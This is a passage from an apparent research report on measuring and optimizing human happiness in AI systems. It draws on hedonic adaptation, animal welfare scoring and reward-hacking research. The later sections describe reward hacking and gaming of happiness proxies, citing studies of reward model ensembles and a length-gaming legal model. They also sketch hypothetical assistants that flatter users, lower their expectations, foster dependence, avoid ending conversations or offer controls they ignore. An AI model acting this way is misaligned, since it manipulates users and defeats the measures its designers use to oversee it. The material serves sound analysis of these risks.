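The studies disagree about divorce and widowhood, although much of the evidence comes from German panel data in both cases. "Consistent with full adaptation" means that Clark and colleagues could not statistically reject full adaptation, which is weaker than showing that it happened. The studies agree on unemployment. *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans and found that, on average, people who lost their jobs did not fully recover even after they found new ones. People with the most severe disabilities were 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied than before they became disabled.

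Averages also hide large differences between people. After marriage, some people stayed above their earlier level of happiness for years and others stayed below it, and these changes varied almost as much as people's baselines did. Over 17 years, 24 percent of one German sample moved significantly from their starting level.

So k seems to be well below 1 for some events, but most of the clearest examples are harmful ones, and there is less evidence for lasting gains. *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation Among Former Singles* reports that singles in Britain and Germany who moved in with a partner gained up to 0.48 standard deviations in life satisfaction in the first year, but the gain did not clearly last for three years. Diener and colleagues cite experiments in which simple online exercises raised happiness for at least six months. If bad events do have more lasting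 effects than good ones, a system that helped people find work or manage an illness might do more lasting good than one that supplied treats.

All the panel results in the table are about life satisfaction. The pleasure of an evening's entertainment may fade faster or slower. People who seem to have adapted may also have changed how they use the scale.

### Tolerance and growing wanting

The model's baseline can represent changes in expectations as well as changes in the body, such as tolerance, where a repeated dose has less and less effect. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) reviews classical accounts of adaptation, including opponent-process theory, which also offers an explanation for why stopping feels bad. In this theory, an emotional reaction triggers an opposite one, which starts and fades more slowly and grows stronger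 with repetition. Someone's first coffee gives them a lift, but after a year of daily coffee, the same cup mostly prevents the tiredness and headache they would have without it.

Food may produce a milder version of the adaptation seen with drugs. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (Janbandhu, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent stimulation by rich food may make the brain's opioid receptors less responsive. The paper is a narrative review, and the researchers warn that their choice of studies could have biased it. They also found unclear evidence on beta-endorphin, one of the main natural opioids, in obesity.

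Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory of addiction proposes that people can want a drug more as they like it less, instead of losing interest. Sensitization to drug cues increases wanting while tolerance reduces liking, and the sensitization can persist long after someone stops taking the drug.

A system that optimized engagement could easily miss the change. Suppose liking and wanting both start at 1, each exposure reduces liking by 10 percent and increases wanting by 2 percent, and engagement is the sum of the two, as in the budget model.

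| Exposures | Liking | Wanting | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 2.21 | 2.22 |

Engagement dips and then recovers to a new high, but by then users get almost no pleasure from the product. Someone looking only at engagement might conclude that users had learned to appreciate it.

Nobody has established that software can cause sensitization in this sense. In the month-long trial, the companion chatbot became less appealing to participants while their sadness at parting from it grew, which fits the pattern but has other explanations. The woman who used her brain stimulator all day is a more extreme case, though her electrode acted on the brain directly.

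### Designing for adaptation

A test has to last long enough for adaptation to show. Suppose a thrilling feature gives a liking of 10 at first but has k = 0.9, a modest one gives 4 with k = 0.5, and adaptation proceeds at a = 0.1 per day. Daily ratings are higher for the thrilling feature for almost three weeks, and a one-day test would show a wide gap. After that, ratings are higher for the modest feature, settling at 2 while the other settles at 1. The modest feature's total liking takes about 70 days to overtake the thrilling one's, so a designer who compares monthly totals would still choose the wrong feature. Asking users to predict the outcome would not reliably replace a longer test. Odermatt and Stutzer (2017), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, compared people's forecasts after major events with their actual satisfaction five years later, and found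 systematic errors that seemed to come at least partly from unforeseen adaptation.

Training a system on long-term liking is riskier than testing it over a long period. A system rewarded for a year of liking can raise its score by lowering the user's expectations, which does little for a system rewarded for the next session because liking increases only later.

Spacing and variety can also help, but only under a condition that is easy to overlook. In the full-adaptation model, alternating a stimulus with nothing gained the person nothing, because each gap felt as bad as each session felt good. A satiation model for a recommender makes a different assumption. It gives each kind of item its own baseline, which rises when the system shows that kind and falls when it doesn't, and it assumes that people don't suffer from the absence of kinds they are not being shown. With a = 0.1 and items worth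 10 when fresh, enjoyment eventually settles at these levels:

| Kinds of item in rotation | Enjoyment of each item |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 9.4 |

People tire of one food but not of others, which supports the idea of separate baselines. Rotation works less well if people also get used to being entertained in general, because variety within the app would not lower that shared baseline. A designer could check for a shared baseline by giving a random group of users less of everything for a few weeks and asking how they felt during and after that period.

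Spacing out major life events seems to have only a small benefit. Frijters, Krekel and Ulker (2022), in *Should Bads Be Inflicted All at Once, Like Machiavelli Said?*, analysed 18 kinds of event in an Australian panel, including promotions, marriages and bereavements. They estimated that spreading good events evenly would increase their total benefit by only about 2 percent, while spreading bad ones would reduce the harm by about 10 percent. These estimates provide little evidence about songs or videos, which people can play many times a day.

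Limiting a stimulus's intensity reduces average pleasure less than it might seem when adaptation is nearly complete. With k = 1 and a = 0.1, halving the strongest permitted stimulus from 20 to 10 lowers the highest possible average pleasure over 1,000 steps from 0.2 to 0.1. It also halves the worst drop when the stimulus stops, from −20 to −10. With k = 0.8, the same limit lowers lasting pleasure by 2 units at every step, so a strict cap makes most sense for things people get used to almost completely.

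A cap also has to cover whatever the system can escalate. If designers limit the number of notifications, an optimizer may make each one more alarming. Designers can look for escalation by tracking how much stimulation it takes to produce the same reported pleasure. If a companion chatbot needed one compliment per conversation to earn an average enjoyment rating of 7 in January, and needs six by June, its rating has held steady only because it gives more compliments.

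## How animal welfare science combines indicators

Ratings, clicks, smiles and sensors each fail in different ways, so a designer will probably need several measures. Animal welfare scientists have long faced the same problem, because animals can't tell them how they feel. They infer animals' feelings from several imperfect signs, and some have written formal rules for combining those signs into one assessment of a whole farm.

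### What each kind of indicator tracks

In *Wanting, liking and welfare*, Gygax (2017) applied the distinction between wanting and liking to animal welfare, in an account of how feelings help control vertebrate behaviour. The table below applies the same distinction to the main kinds of indicator. Its entries are rough judgements based on what each indicator records.

| Indicator | What researchers do | Component it mainly tracks | Main weakness |
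|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Count lame, thin or sick animals | None directly, though pain spoils pleasure | A healthy animal can be miserable |
| Behaviour | Record play, grooming, fights or retreat from people | A mixture | One behaviour can have several causes |
| Stress hormones | Measure cortisol or a related hormone | None, since they mostly follow arousal | Pleasant excitement can raise them too |
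| Preference test | Let an animal choose between two pens | Wanting and learning | The better of two bad pens still wins |
| Effort test | Make a door heavier until the animal gives up | Wanting | The pull can exceed the pleasure |
| Judgement-bias test | See how an animal reads an ambiguous cue | Learning, in the form of expectations | The link from expectations to mood is an inference |

In a judgement-bias test, a researcher might teach a hen that a white bowl holds food and a black bowl does not, then offer a grey one. A hen that runs to the grey bowl seems to expect food, and researchers take this optimism as a sign of a good mood.

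No indicator in the table measures liking directly. The taste reactivity test comes closer, but it is impractical for a farm inspector.

### What hens choose and how their bodies respond

For about 30 years, some researchers measured how animals responded to different conditions while others studied which conditions animals chose, largely in isolation from each other. Nicol, Caplen and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens*. They recorded more than 100 responses from each hen in each set of tests, and measured which environment the hens chose from every pair. If hens choose in their own interests, a valid welfare indicator should differ between the environments they choose and the ones they reject.

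Some indicators were associated with hens' choices between environments. In preferred environments, hens had a lower body temperature, less glucose in their blood and a lower ratio of two kinds of white blood cell, which tends to rise under stress. They also reacted less to new things, digested their feed better and groomed themselves more. But many indicators that researchers had believed to be valid showed no association with choice. Because so many responses were compared, some of the matches may be due to chance.

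Paul, Browne and Mendl (2022), in *Assessing animal welfare*, added a judgement-bias test. They kept hens in conditions that most hens had either preferred or avoided in earlier studies, then tested which conditions each hen preferred. Preference again agreed with blood glucose, and also with foraging, pulse rate and the water content of droppings. Judgement bias agreed with none of the other indicators, though the study may have missed a real link. Overall, the approaches did not converge on a precise state of welfare.

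Using choice as the benchmark is an assumption. Hens' consistent choices across time and context support it, but *What do animals want* discusses how asking animals what they want can mislead researchers. The matches suggest that hens are usually drawn to places where their bodies show less strain, but they don't show what would happen if someone made a pen more attractive without making it better to live in.

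### From measures to a class

Welfare Quality, a European research project that began in 2004, made the most ambitious attempt to combine such indicators. Its *Assessment protocol for cattle* (2009) turns about 30 measures of a dairy herd into scores on twelve criteria, then into scores on four principles, and finally into one overall class.

| Principle | Criteria | Examples of what the assessor records for dairy cows |
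|---|---|---|
| Good feeding | Absence of hunger, absence of thirst | Very lean cows; number, flow and cleanliness of drinkers |
| Good housing | Comfort when resting, comfortable temperature, ease of movement | Seconds a cow takes to lie down; days spent tethered |
| Good health | Absence of injuries, of disease, and of pain from procedures | Lameness, udder infections, removal of horns |
| Appropriate behaviour | Social behaviour, other behaviour, relationship with people, positive emotional state | Head butts, days at pasture, how close a person can get |

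To assess positive emotional state, the assessor watches the herd for up to 20 minutes and then marks on a line how well each of 20 terms, such as "relaxed" and "bored", describes the herd. The protocol has no measure of temperature, so it uses the better of the other two housing scores instead.

Each criterion gets a score from 0 (the worst situation found on farms) to 100 (the best), with 50 as neutral. For lameness, the protocol first adds up the affected cows, counting a severely lame cow three and a half times as much as a moderately lame one. It then converts the total into a score using a curve fitted to experts' ratings of imaginary farms.

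### The Choquet integral

The next step combines the criterion scores within each principle. An average would allow compensation, meaning that a good score on one indicator makes up for a bad score on another. Plenty of food would then offset a lack of water. The protocol uses a Choquet integral instead, a formula that starts from the worst score and gives only partial credit for anything above it. With two criteria,

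principle score = lower score + w × (higher score − lower score)

where w is the weight of whichever criterion has the higher score. For dairy cows, w is 0.12 if absence of hunger is higher and 0.27 if absence of thirst is higher. With more criteria, the formula climbs from the worst score to the next worst and so on, and at each step the weight depends on which criteria score at least that well.

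| Absence of hunger | Absence of thirst | Average | Good feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| 25 | 75 | 50 | 39 |
| 75 | 25 | 50 | 31 |

All four farms have the same average, but the Choquet score falls as the gap between the two criterion scores widens. Choquet scoring also affects which criterion is more worth improving. On the farm in the third row, raising the hunger score by 25 points would add about 18 points to the principle score, while raising the thirst score by 25 would add about 7.

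Compensation is still possible, since the third farm scores 39 rather than 25. The last step, which uses thresholds, allows more of it. After a tolerance of five points, a farm is "enhanced" if it scores at least 15 on every principle and at least 50 on two of them. A farm with scores of 52, 52, 16 and 16 qualifies, while a farm with 49 on all four is only "acceptable", even though it has no serious weakness and a much higher average.

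### Clean drinkers and lame cows

The protocol's designers preferred to measure the animals themselves, but signs of dehydration appear only in extreme cases, so they used the drinkers as a proxy for thirst. Suppose a dairy farm has enough working drinkers, with at least two available to each cow, and scores 60 for absence of hunger. If the drinkers are dirty, the farm scores 32 for absence of thirst and about 35 for good feeding. Cleaning them raises those scores to 100 and about 71. Clean water is good for cows, but cleaning the drinkers probably doesn't improve their lives that much.

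In *Navigating the iceberg*, Heath, Browne and colleagues (2014) looked at 92 dairy farms in England and Wales for measures that could predict a farm's Welfare Quality class without the full assessment. Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023), who include some of the protocol's designers, cite this work in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows* among the evidence that the number and cleanliness of drinkers affect the result too much. They also report that de Graaf, in *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores to changing values*, found that the death rate affected it too little.

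Lardy and colleagues give an example of excessive compensation among diseases. If half the cows on a farm have udder infections but the herd has no other disease, the farm still scores 64.5 for absence of disease. The protocol sorts health problems into eight areas and raises an alarm when a problem passes a threshold, which is 17.5 percent of cows for udder infections. One alarm out of a possible eight lowers the score only a little, and by the same amount whether 18 percent of the cows are infected or all of them.

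A smaller set of well-chosen measures would be easier to understand but would lose information. *Time-Consuming, but Necessary* compared 96 measures on 51 English dairy farms. The share of lame cows correlated with 33 other measures, the most of any measure. Most of the correlations were weak to moderate, so few measures could stand in for the rest.

### Who bears the harm

Adding up scores for a herd also requires deciding how to weigh one animal's suffering against another's. *Aggregating animal welfare indicators* (Sandøe, Corr and colleagues, 2019) compares two farms with the same number of problems, which are concentrated in 10 percent of the animals on the first farm and spread across 30 percent on the second. Fewer animals suffer on the first farm, but they suffer more. The protocol can't distinguish the farms because it counts lame cows and thin cows without recording whether they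 are the same cows.

An average can indicate that welfare has declined even when severe problems have become much rarer. Sandøe and colleagues report how well Danish broiler chickens walked, on a scale from 0 (perfectly) to 5 (unable to walk). Between 1998/99 and 2011, the share of birds scoring 3 or worse, many of which were probably in pain, fell from 30 to 4 percent. But the share scoring 2, a mild abnormality, rose from 24 to 83 percent, and birds with good scores became rare. The average therefore worsened from 1.66 to 1.91, although someone who cares most about severe pain would call the change a great improvement.

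The lameness curve has a related problem. Sandøe, Forkman and colleagues (2017), in *Should the contribution of one additional lame cow depend on how many*, point out that an extra lame cow lowers a farm's score more when few of its cows are lame than when many are. In a herd of 100, the first severely lame cow lowers the lameness score by nearly 8 points, but when half the herd is already severely lame, one more lowers it by about 0.4.

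This creates a loophole for anyone who controls more than one herd. If two herds of 100 cows each have 10 severely lame cows, each herd gets a lameness score of about 47. If the owner swaps cows so that all 20 lame ones are in the same herd, that herd scores 29 and the other scores 100. The average rises to 64, although no cow's lameness has changed.

Sandøe and colleagues object more broadly that the weights conceal ethical choices. The experts who set the lameness curve were partly judging whether a farm ought to act, which depends on what is acceptable as well as on the cows' condition. Further rounds of weighting then made it hard to see what the earlier ones had assumed. The class thresholds also reflect what farms already achieve. The project considered requiring a farm to reach a class's standard on every principle, but rejected the rule as unrealistic because half of the farms visited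 would have failed and the rest would have been rated only acceptable.

### The designers' replies

Some of the designers had discussed these choices with philosophers, including Sandøe, in *Highlighting ethical decisions underlying the scoring of animal welfare* (Veissier, Jensen and colleagues, 2011). They accepted that every scoring system contains value judgements and argued that designers should state them openly. They based their own judgements on consultation with animal scientists, social scientists and people with a stake in farming, and 55 focus groups in seven countries also discussed the project's twelve criteria. The designers gave much more weight to the worst-off animals but still counted minor problems. They limited compensation because most people thought good scores should not make up for bad ones.

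They also had a practical reason for scoring criteria instead of individual animals. A farmer knows what to work on after learning that too many cows are lame, but not after learning that a third of the herd is in a bad state. This is a good reason for a system that gives advice, but answering the objection about concentrated harm would require a second tally by animal.

Lardy and colleagues responded to the technical criticisms by changing the formulas. Their version replaces the thresholds for the number of drinkers with a gradual scale. For disease, it scores each disorder separately and combines only the three lowest scores, again with a Choquet integral. If udder infections scored 10 and every other disorder scored 100, the result would be

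10 + 0.155 × (100 − 10) ≈ 24

so one severe problem can no longer hide behind several good scores.

The revision fitted experts' overall judgements slightly better on 44 farms, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061), and no better on another 60. It reduced the influence of the number of drinkers but slightly increased the influence of their cleanliness, which had a larger average effect on the overall class than any other measure. Part of that effect comes from the test, which could only change drinkers from clean to dirty, with no level in between. Even so, cleaning the drinkers remains an unusually easy way to improve a farm's score.

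### Validating an indicator of a hidden feeling

Better formulas for combining indicators help little if the indicators don't track animals' feelings. Agreement with experts can't show that they do, because experts can't observe the feelings either. *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare* (Browning, 2023) proposes a way to test an indicator without direct access to what it is meant to measure.

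The method depends on the difference between causes and effects. Food and company are causal indicators, because they change how an animal feels. Calls and ear positions are effect indicators, because the feeling changes them. Browning's procedure has four steps:

1. Assume a plausible link between one indicator and the feeling, such as that goats feel better with access to food.
2. Vary that cause and see whether an indicator of the other type, such as ear position, changes with it.
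3. Repeat the test using a different assumption, such as that goats feel worse when isolated.
4. Once an indicator has passed several tests, use it to check others.

A single test is only as reliable as its starting assumption. But if a goat's ear position responds as predicted to both food and company, it is more likely that ear position is connected to how the goat feels than that both results are coincidences. The assumptions must be independent, so that one mistake would not affect every test. Browning takes the example from an experiment by Elodie Briefer and colleagues, who compared goats' ear positions, calls and heart rates in such situations.

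Tests that use food and company may not be independent enough for a designer who needs to separate liking from wanting. A goat that can see food but can't reach it lacks the pleasure of eating and probably also has a strong, frustrated urge to eat. An isolated goat may want company just as badly. An indicator of frustrated wanting could therefore pass both tests. To rule this out, at least one test has to change wanting without changing liking, as the dopamine experiments in rats did.

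The procedure could also work for people, who have the advantage of being able to report their feelings. Researchers could assume that a favourite meal is pleasant, check whether a smile detector responds to it, and repeat the test with a good joke and with relief from a headache. Self-reports would be another line of evidence, not the only standard.

### From farm audits to AI systems

Some organizations in Spain and Finland use the protocol to certify farms, which gives farmers a reason to score well. Assessors visit by appointment and judge the drinkers as they find them. They rely on the manager for some facts, such as how many animals died in the past year and whether the farm uses pain relief when removing horns. A farmer could scrub the drinkers the day before or give a flattering answer, but this possibility does not show how often farmers do so.

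Even a valid indicator can be manipulated. Sandøe and colleagues note that many lame chickens walk normally after a painkiller, which is good evidence that pain was making them limp. But a dose on the morning of an inspection could also improve a flock's walking score, and the pain would return once the drug wore off.

Farmers spend most of their effort running the farm and have limited time to look for such tricks. An AI system optimizing a happiness score would search much harder, and it could act on the indicators directly, all day, by prompting smiles or choosing when to ask for a rating. A Choquet integral would direct this effort toward the worst score, which helps only if the easiest way to raise that score is to improve what it measures. If the score can instead be raised by a superficial fix, like scrubbing a dirty drinker, the system will find that fix.

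Two features of farm audits are still worth copying. Welfare Quality separates inspection from advice, so the assessor does not normally tell the farmer how to improve. An AI company could likewise have outsiders measure users' happiness, at times the system can't predict and with questions it has never seen. The protocol's weights and thresholds are also public, so critics could find the problems with drinkers and lame cows. A company could publish how it weighs enjoyment against sleep, or one user's misery against another's mild pleasure, and let users object.

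Developers would also need to repeat the validation after the system has learned. Ear position passed its tests when food and company were the causes, so those tests provide no evidence about ears held in place by a clip. If a chatbot has learned to make people laugh with a certain kind of joke, researchers could withhold that kind of joke from a random half of users and check whether other signs of enjoyment, which the system had no incentive to raise, fall along with the laughter.

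## Combining several happiness measures into one objective

The designers of an AI system have to choose a rule for combining happiness measures in advance, and the system then searches for whatever raises the combined score. A rule that scores today's outcomes sensibly can still give high scores to new, bad outcomes that the system finds. A farm inspector, by contrast, combines scores after a visit, when nobody can change them.

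### Five ways to use a measure

| Rule | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Raises the total of all the scores, each multiplied by a weight | A high score makes up for a low one |
| Minimum | Raises whichever score is lowest | Needs comparable scales, and one faulty measure can dominate |
| Thresholds | Raises one score while keeping the others above set levels | Gains nothing by exceeding a threshold |
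| Veto | Avoids any action that sets off an alarm | May silence the alarm, or do nothing at all |
| Audit only | Nothing, since the score never affects its reward | People learn of harm only after it has happened |

The Choquet integral used to score animal welfare on farms falls between a weighted average and a minimum. A veto resembles a threshold but applies to each case. A threshold usually applies to an average, which can hide one user's sleepless week among a thousand normal ones.

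Vetoes can't form an objective by themselves, since an assistant could avoid almost all of them by never speaking. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that telling a news recommender not to promote false information gives it no guidance on which true stories to pick.

A happiness measure reserved for auditing should stay informative the longest, because the system has no reason to influence it. However, its designers can still make it less informative by using it to choose among many versions of the system.

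### The budget model with two measures

The budget model can show how much the choice of rule matters. As before, the system has 10 units of effort, and liking has a cost of 4. There are now two measures, each with its own loophole. The first loophole is cheap, with a cost of 0.1, and the second has a cost of 1. If L is liking and A and B are the amounts of each loophole used,

first measure = L + A

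second measure = L + B

effort = (4L² + 0.1A² + B²) / 2 = 10

Suppose the system maximizes the average of the two measures. A unit of liking raises both measures, while a unit of either loophole raises only one, so it adds half as much to the average. At the best allocation, 4L = 0.2A = 2B. Substituting A = 20L and B = 2L into the effort formula gives 48L² = 20, so liking is about 0.65. The system puts most of its effort into the loophole that is easier to exploit.

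If the system maximizes the lower of the two measures instead, it gains nothing by raising one alone, so it uses both loopholes equally. Together they require 1.1, so 4L = 1.1A and liking is about 1.04.

| What the system maximizes | Liking | First loophole | Second loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure alone | 0.35 | 13.97 | 0 |
| Second measure alone | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Average of both | 0.65 | 12.91 | 1.29 |
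| Lower of the two | 1.04 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| First measure, with the second at least 4 | 0.97 | 8.40 | 3.03 |
| Second measure, with the first at least 4 | 1.04 | 2.96 | 3.85 |

Averaging in the easily gamed measure leaves the user worse off than ignoring it. Even using the minimum is only slightly better than using the second measure alone, and the result is far below the 2.24 the system could achieve by working only on liking.

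A weighted sum can match the minimum if its designers know what the loopholes cost. Weights of 1/11 on the first measure and 10/11 on the second produce the same allocation. The minimum has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know the costs. When both loopholes cost 1, the right weights are equal, so the average and the minimum both give a liking of 1.29.

The minimum depends on the scales, though. If people answer the first question five points more generously, the first measure is never the lower one, so the system ignores it and liking falls back to 1. The same shift would not change what a system maximizing the average does.

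Now suppose a single action of cost 1, perhaps flattery, raises both measures equally, and neither has another loophole. The two measures are then always equal, so the combining rule makes no difference, and liking is 1, as it was with one measure.

Adding measures helps only if their loopholes are separate. If the objective is the minimum of the measures, ten measures with separate loopholes of cost 1 would bring liking to 1.89. If they also shared one loophole of cost 1, liking would fall to 0.96, and adding more measures could not raise it above 1.

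Before the system starts to optimize, it uses no loopholes, so both measures equal liking and agree perfectly. This is true in every version of the example, yet liking after optimizing both measures ranges from 0.65 to 1.29. Designers therefore can't tell which version they are in from how well the measures correlate before optimization. They have to ask whether one action could raise both measures without raising liking.

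### When a proxy cannot be gamed

A clever enough combination of happiness measures might have no loopholes. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is possible. They call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if no change in the system's behaviour can raise one while lowering the other.

They give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because the robot would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a proxy can leave things out if together they matter less than any one thing it includes.

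This safe case depends on the robot having only eight possible cleaning plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward scores all behaviours equally.

The argument uses mixtures that follow the best behaviour with probability p and the worst behaviour otherwise. Suppose some third behaviour is as good as the mixture with p = 0.4 by the true reward, and as good as the one with p = 0.6 by the proxy. The mixture with p = 0.5 is then better than the third behaviour by the true reward and worse by the proxy, so the true reward and the proxy form a hackable pair. To avoid this, the two values of p must match for every behaviour, which means that the two rewards rank all behaviours identically.

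A weighted sum of happiness measures, added up over time, is a reward of the kind the theorem covers. Unless the sum ranks all behaviours as the person's actual happiness would, some change in behaviour raises the sum and lowers happiness. Considering only behaviours with a high sum doesn't remove the problem. The theorem does not directly cover an objective that takes the lower of two long-run totals, but in the budget model a system can game that objective too.

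The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward counts as hackable if a harmful change in behaviour exists, even if training never finds it. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some behaviour might solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, which is not a realistic worry.

For a finite set of behaviours, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition under which this holds. If each behaviour is described by how often it leads to each situation and action, the descriptions must not all lie on one line. The result doesn't show which proxy is safe, but it gives some reason to let a system choose from a short list of fixed versions instead of inventing its own.

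### Ensembles whose members shared their errors

Combining happiness measures closely resembles a technique in machine learning. Instead of training a chatbot on one reward model, developers can train it on the combined scores of several, hoping that each makes different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), an early and hopeful example, tested the idea against a "gold" reward model.

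Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a more mixed conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different initial training were used to pick the best of 16 answers, they selected different ones more than half the time, and their disagreement grew as the chatbot was trained to score higher on one of them.

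Combining five models helped. The table gives the share of summaries that a larger reward model preferred to the original chatbot's.

| What chose the summary | Share preferred |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five that differed only in their final training | 87.3% |
| Five that also differed in their initial training | 90.0% |

Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed more, but the members still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 percent in the human data to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length. When they rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be false. Every model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so combining the scores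 could not prevent them.

The minimum did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, and the mean usually did about as well as any of them or better. Based on the budget model, this may be because models that learned from the same data probably have loopholes that are about equally hard to exploit, in which case the minimum has no advantage. The minimum is also sensitive to a mistaken low score from any one model.

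In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that if reward models' errors are independent and average to zero, training on the mean of n models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. They also proved that if the models share a bias, adding more of them leads to a chatbot that optimizes the bias.

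A weighted sum can also fail when its parts look different. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) rewarded a language model's answers to yes-or-no legal questions for their number of citations, amount of legal jargon and length, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. All three rose, but length rose most despite having the lowest weight. The model filled its limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) and usually ran out of room before giving an answer. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 50 to 7.2 percent. The experiment was designed to fail, since the reward ignored correctness, but it shows that a low weight offers little protection when a feature is easy to increase.

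### What agreement between measures proves

Research on whether AI systems have anything like well-being faces the same question about agreement. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study in which Ren and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two conversations had made them happier, and separately asked them to rate conversations from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47, and they agreed more closely in larger models. This is evidence that the answers are not just noise, but a model could answer both questions consistently without any state resembling pleasure, either by playing a consistent character or by judging which conversation was more worthwhile. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) treats agreement as only one of three tests. Another is whether the supposed state predicts behaviour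 outside the setting that produced it. Agreement between human happiness measures also suggests a common cause, but that cause could be politeness, and the agreement may not last once an AI optimizes for those measures.

### Constrained and robust training

If combining measures can't remove the loopholes, designers can limit how far the system optimizes each measure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 for a reward made of several parts. Developers first run trials without a limit to find the score beyond which quality starts to fall. They then train the real system to reach that score but not exceed it. Finding that score requires a trusted measure of quality, at least during the trials.

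A related approach maximizes one score and sets minimum levels for the rest. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies this kind of training for language models. In both methods, an AI can satisfy a constraint as easily through a loophole as through a real improvement.

Another option is to assume that the proxy is wrong and prepare for the worst. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defined a proxy by its correlation, r, with the true reward in the situations that a known, acceptable version of the system encounters. Outside those situations the two may differ without limit. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained systems to do as well as possible under the worst reward that still has this correlation. They proved that

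true gain ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²)

Here p is the gain on the proxy and D measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from the known version. Gains are in standard deviations. With r = 0.7 and p = 1, the guaranteed gain is about 0.2 if D is 1.5. If D is 3, no gain is guaranteed, and a loss of up to 0.31 is possible. A high score is therefore worth less if it requires unfamiliar behaviour.

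Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, which trains on the proxy and penalises unfamiliar behaviour. In the table, a score of zero means performance equal to the known version's. The worst-case scores leave out situations that the known version never reached.

| Simulated task | True reward, earlier method | True reward, robust method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, robust method |
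|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managing traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Responding to a pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Controlling blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Training a chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The robust method improved the worst case in every task, sometimes enormously. It also prevented a real failure in the pandemic task, where the earlier method ended up worse than the version it started from. But its true reward was lower in three of the five tasks, and its worst case was below zero in all five, so each result would be a loss under some reward consistent with the assumed correlation.

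Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble for the chatbot. On the original scale, it gained the most on the proxy, 0.12 points compared with 0.08 for the robust method and 0.06 for the earlier one. It gained the least on the true reward, 0.15 points compared with 0.35 for the robust method and 0.54 for the earlier one. The ensemble's gain on the true reward was only about twice its margin of error.

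To use this method for happiness, designers would need to know how strongly a measure correlates with liking, but they have no direct measure of liking. Liu and colleagues, who didn't know the correlation either, tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. They suggest starting with a moderate value.

### Three combinations and their shared loopholes

Time spent, star ratings and smiles are easy to collect and would probably agree in ordinary use, but a warm, flattering manner could raise all three. In the month-long trial, relationship-seeking chatbots were more engaging and harder to part from, and people in the advice experiments rated sycophantic replies more highly. Combining these measures would mostly make a company more confident when it mistakes the effects of such a manner for happiness.

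Delayed ratings, advance choice and a distress veto are a much better combination because they are less easily distorted by tempting previews, pleasant endings and averages that hide individual harm. But at least two strategies could get around all three.

An assistant could score well on a combined objective by lowering someone's expectations. It might gradually convince them that most evenings are dull and most friends unreliable. They would then ask for less in advance, rate an ordinary evening more highly and show no distress. An assistant could also score well by creating dependence. Someone who has given up other activities may choose the assistant in advance and sincerely rate it highly. Their distress appears only when the assistant is unavailable, so a system that treats distress as a warning sign could learn to avoid ending conversations.

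The parts of this combination can also conflict. Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender should refuse to show dieting videos to someone who has asked for them but seems to have an eating disorder. Following the user's advance choice would mean showing the videos, but a distress veto may mean refusing, so designers must decide which takes priority. Stray and colleagues also note that controls that do nothing can make users more satisfied, so a system could raise its ratings by offering choices that it ignores.

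**Random-moment ratings, a wearable sensor and a neural marker** could all rise when someone is alarmed and then reassured, even though they look more independent because two of them don't rely on what people report. Direct brain stimulation could also raise all three. Stimulating a site that drives wanting might raise the marker and the arousal that the sensor detects, and people who mistake intense wanting for pleasure would also give high ratings. A chatbot can't stimulate the brain directly, so designers should rule out this method before they connect one to a device that can.

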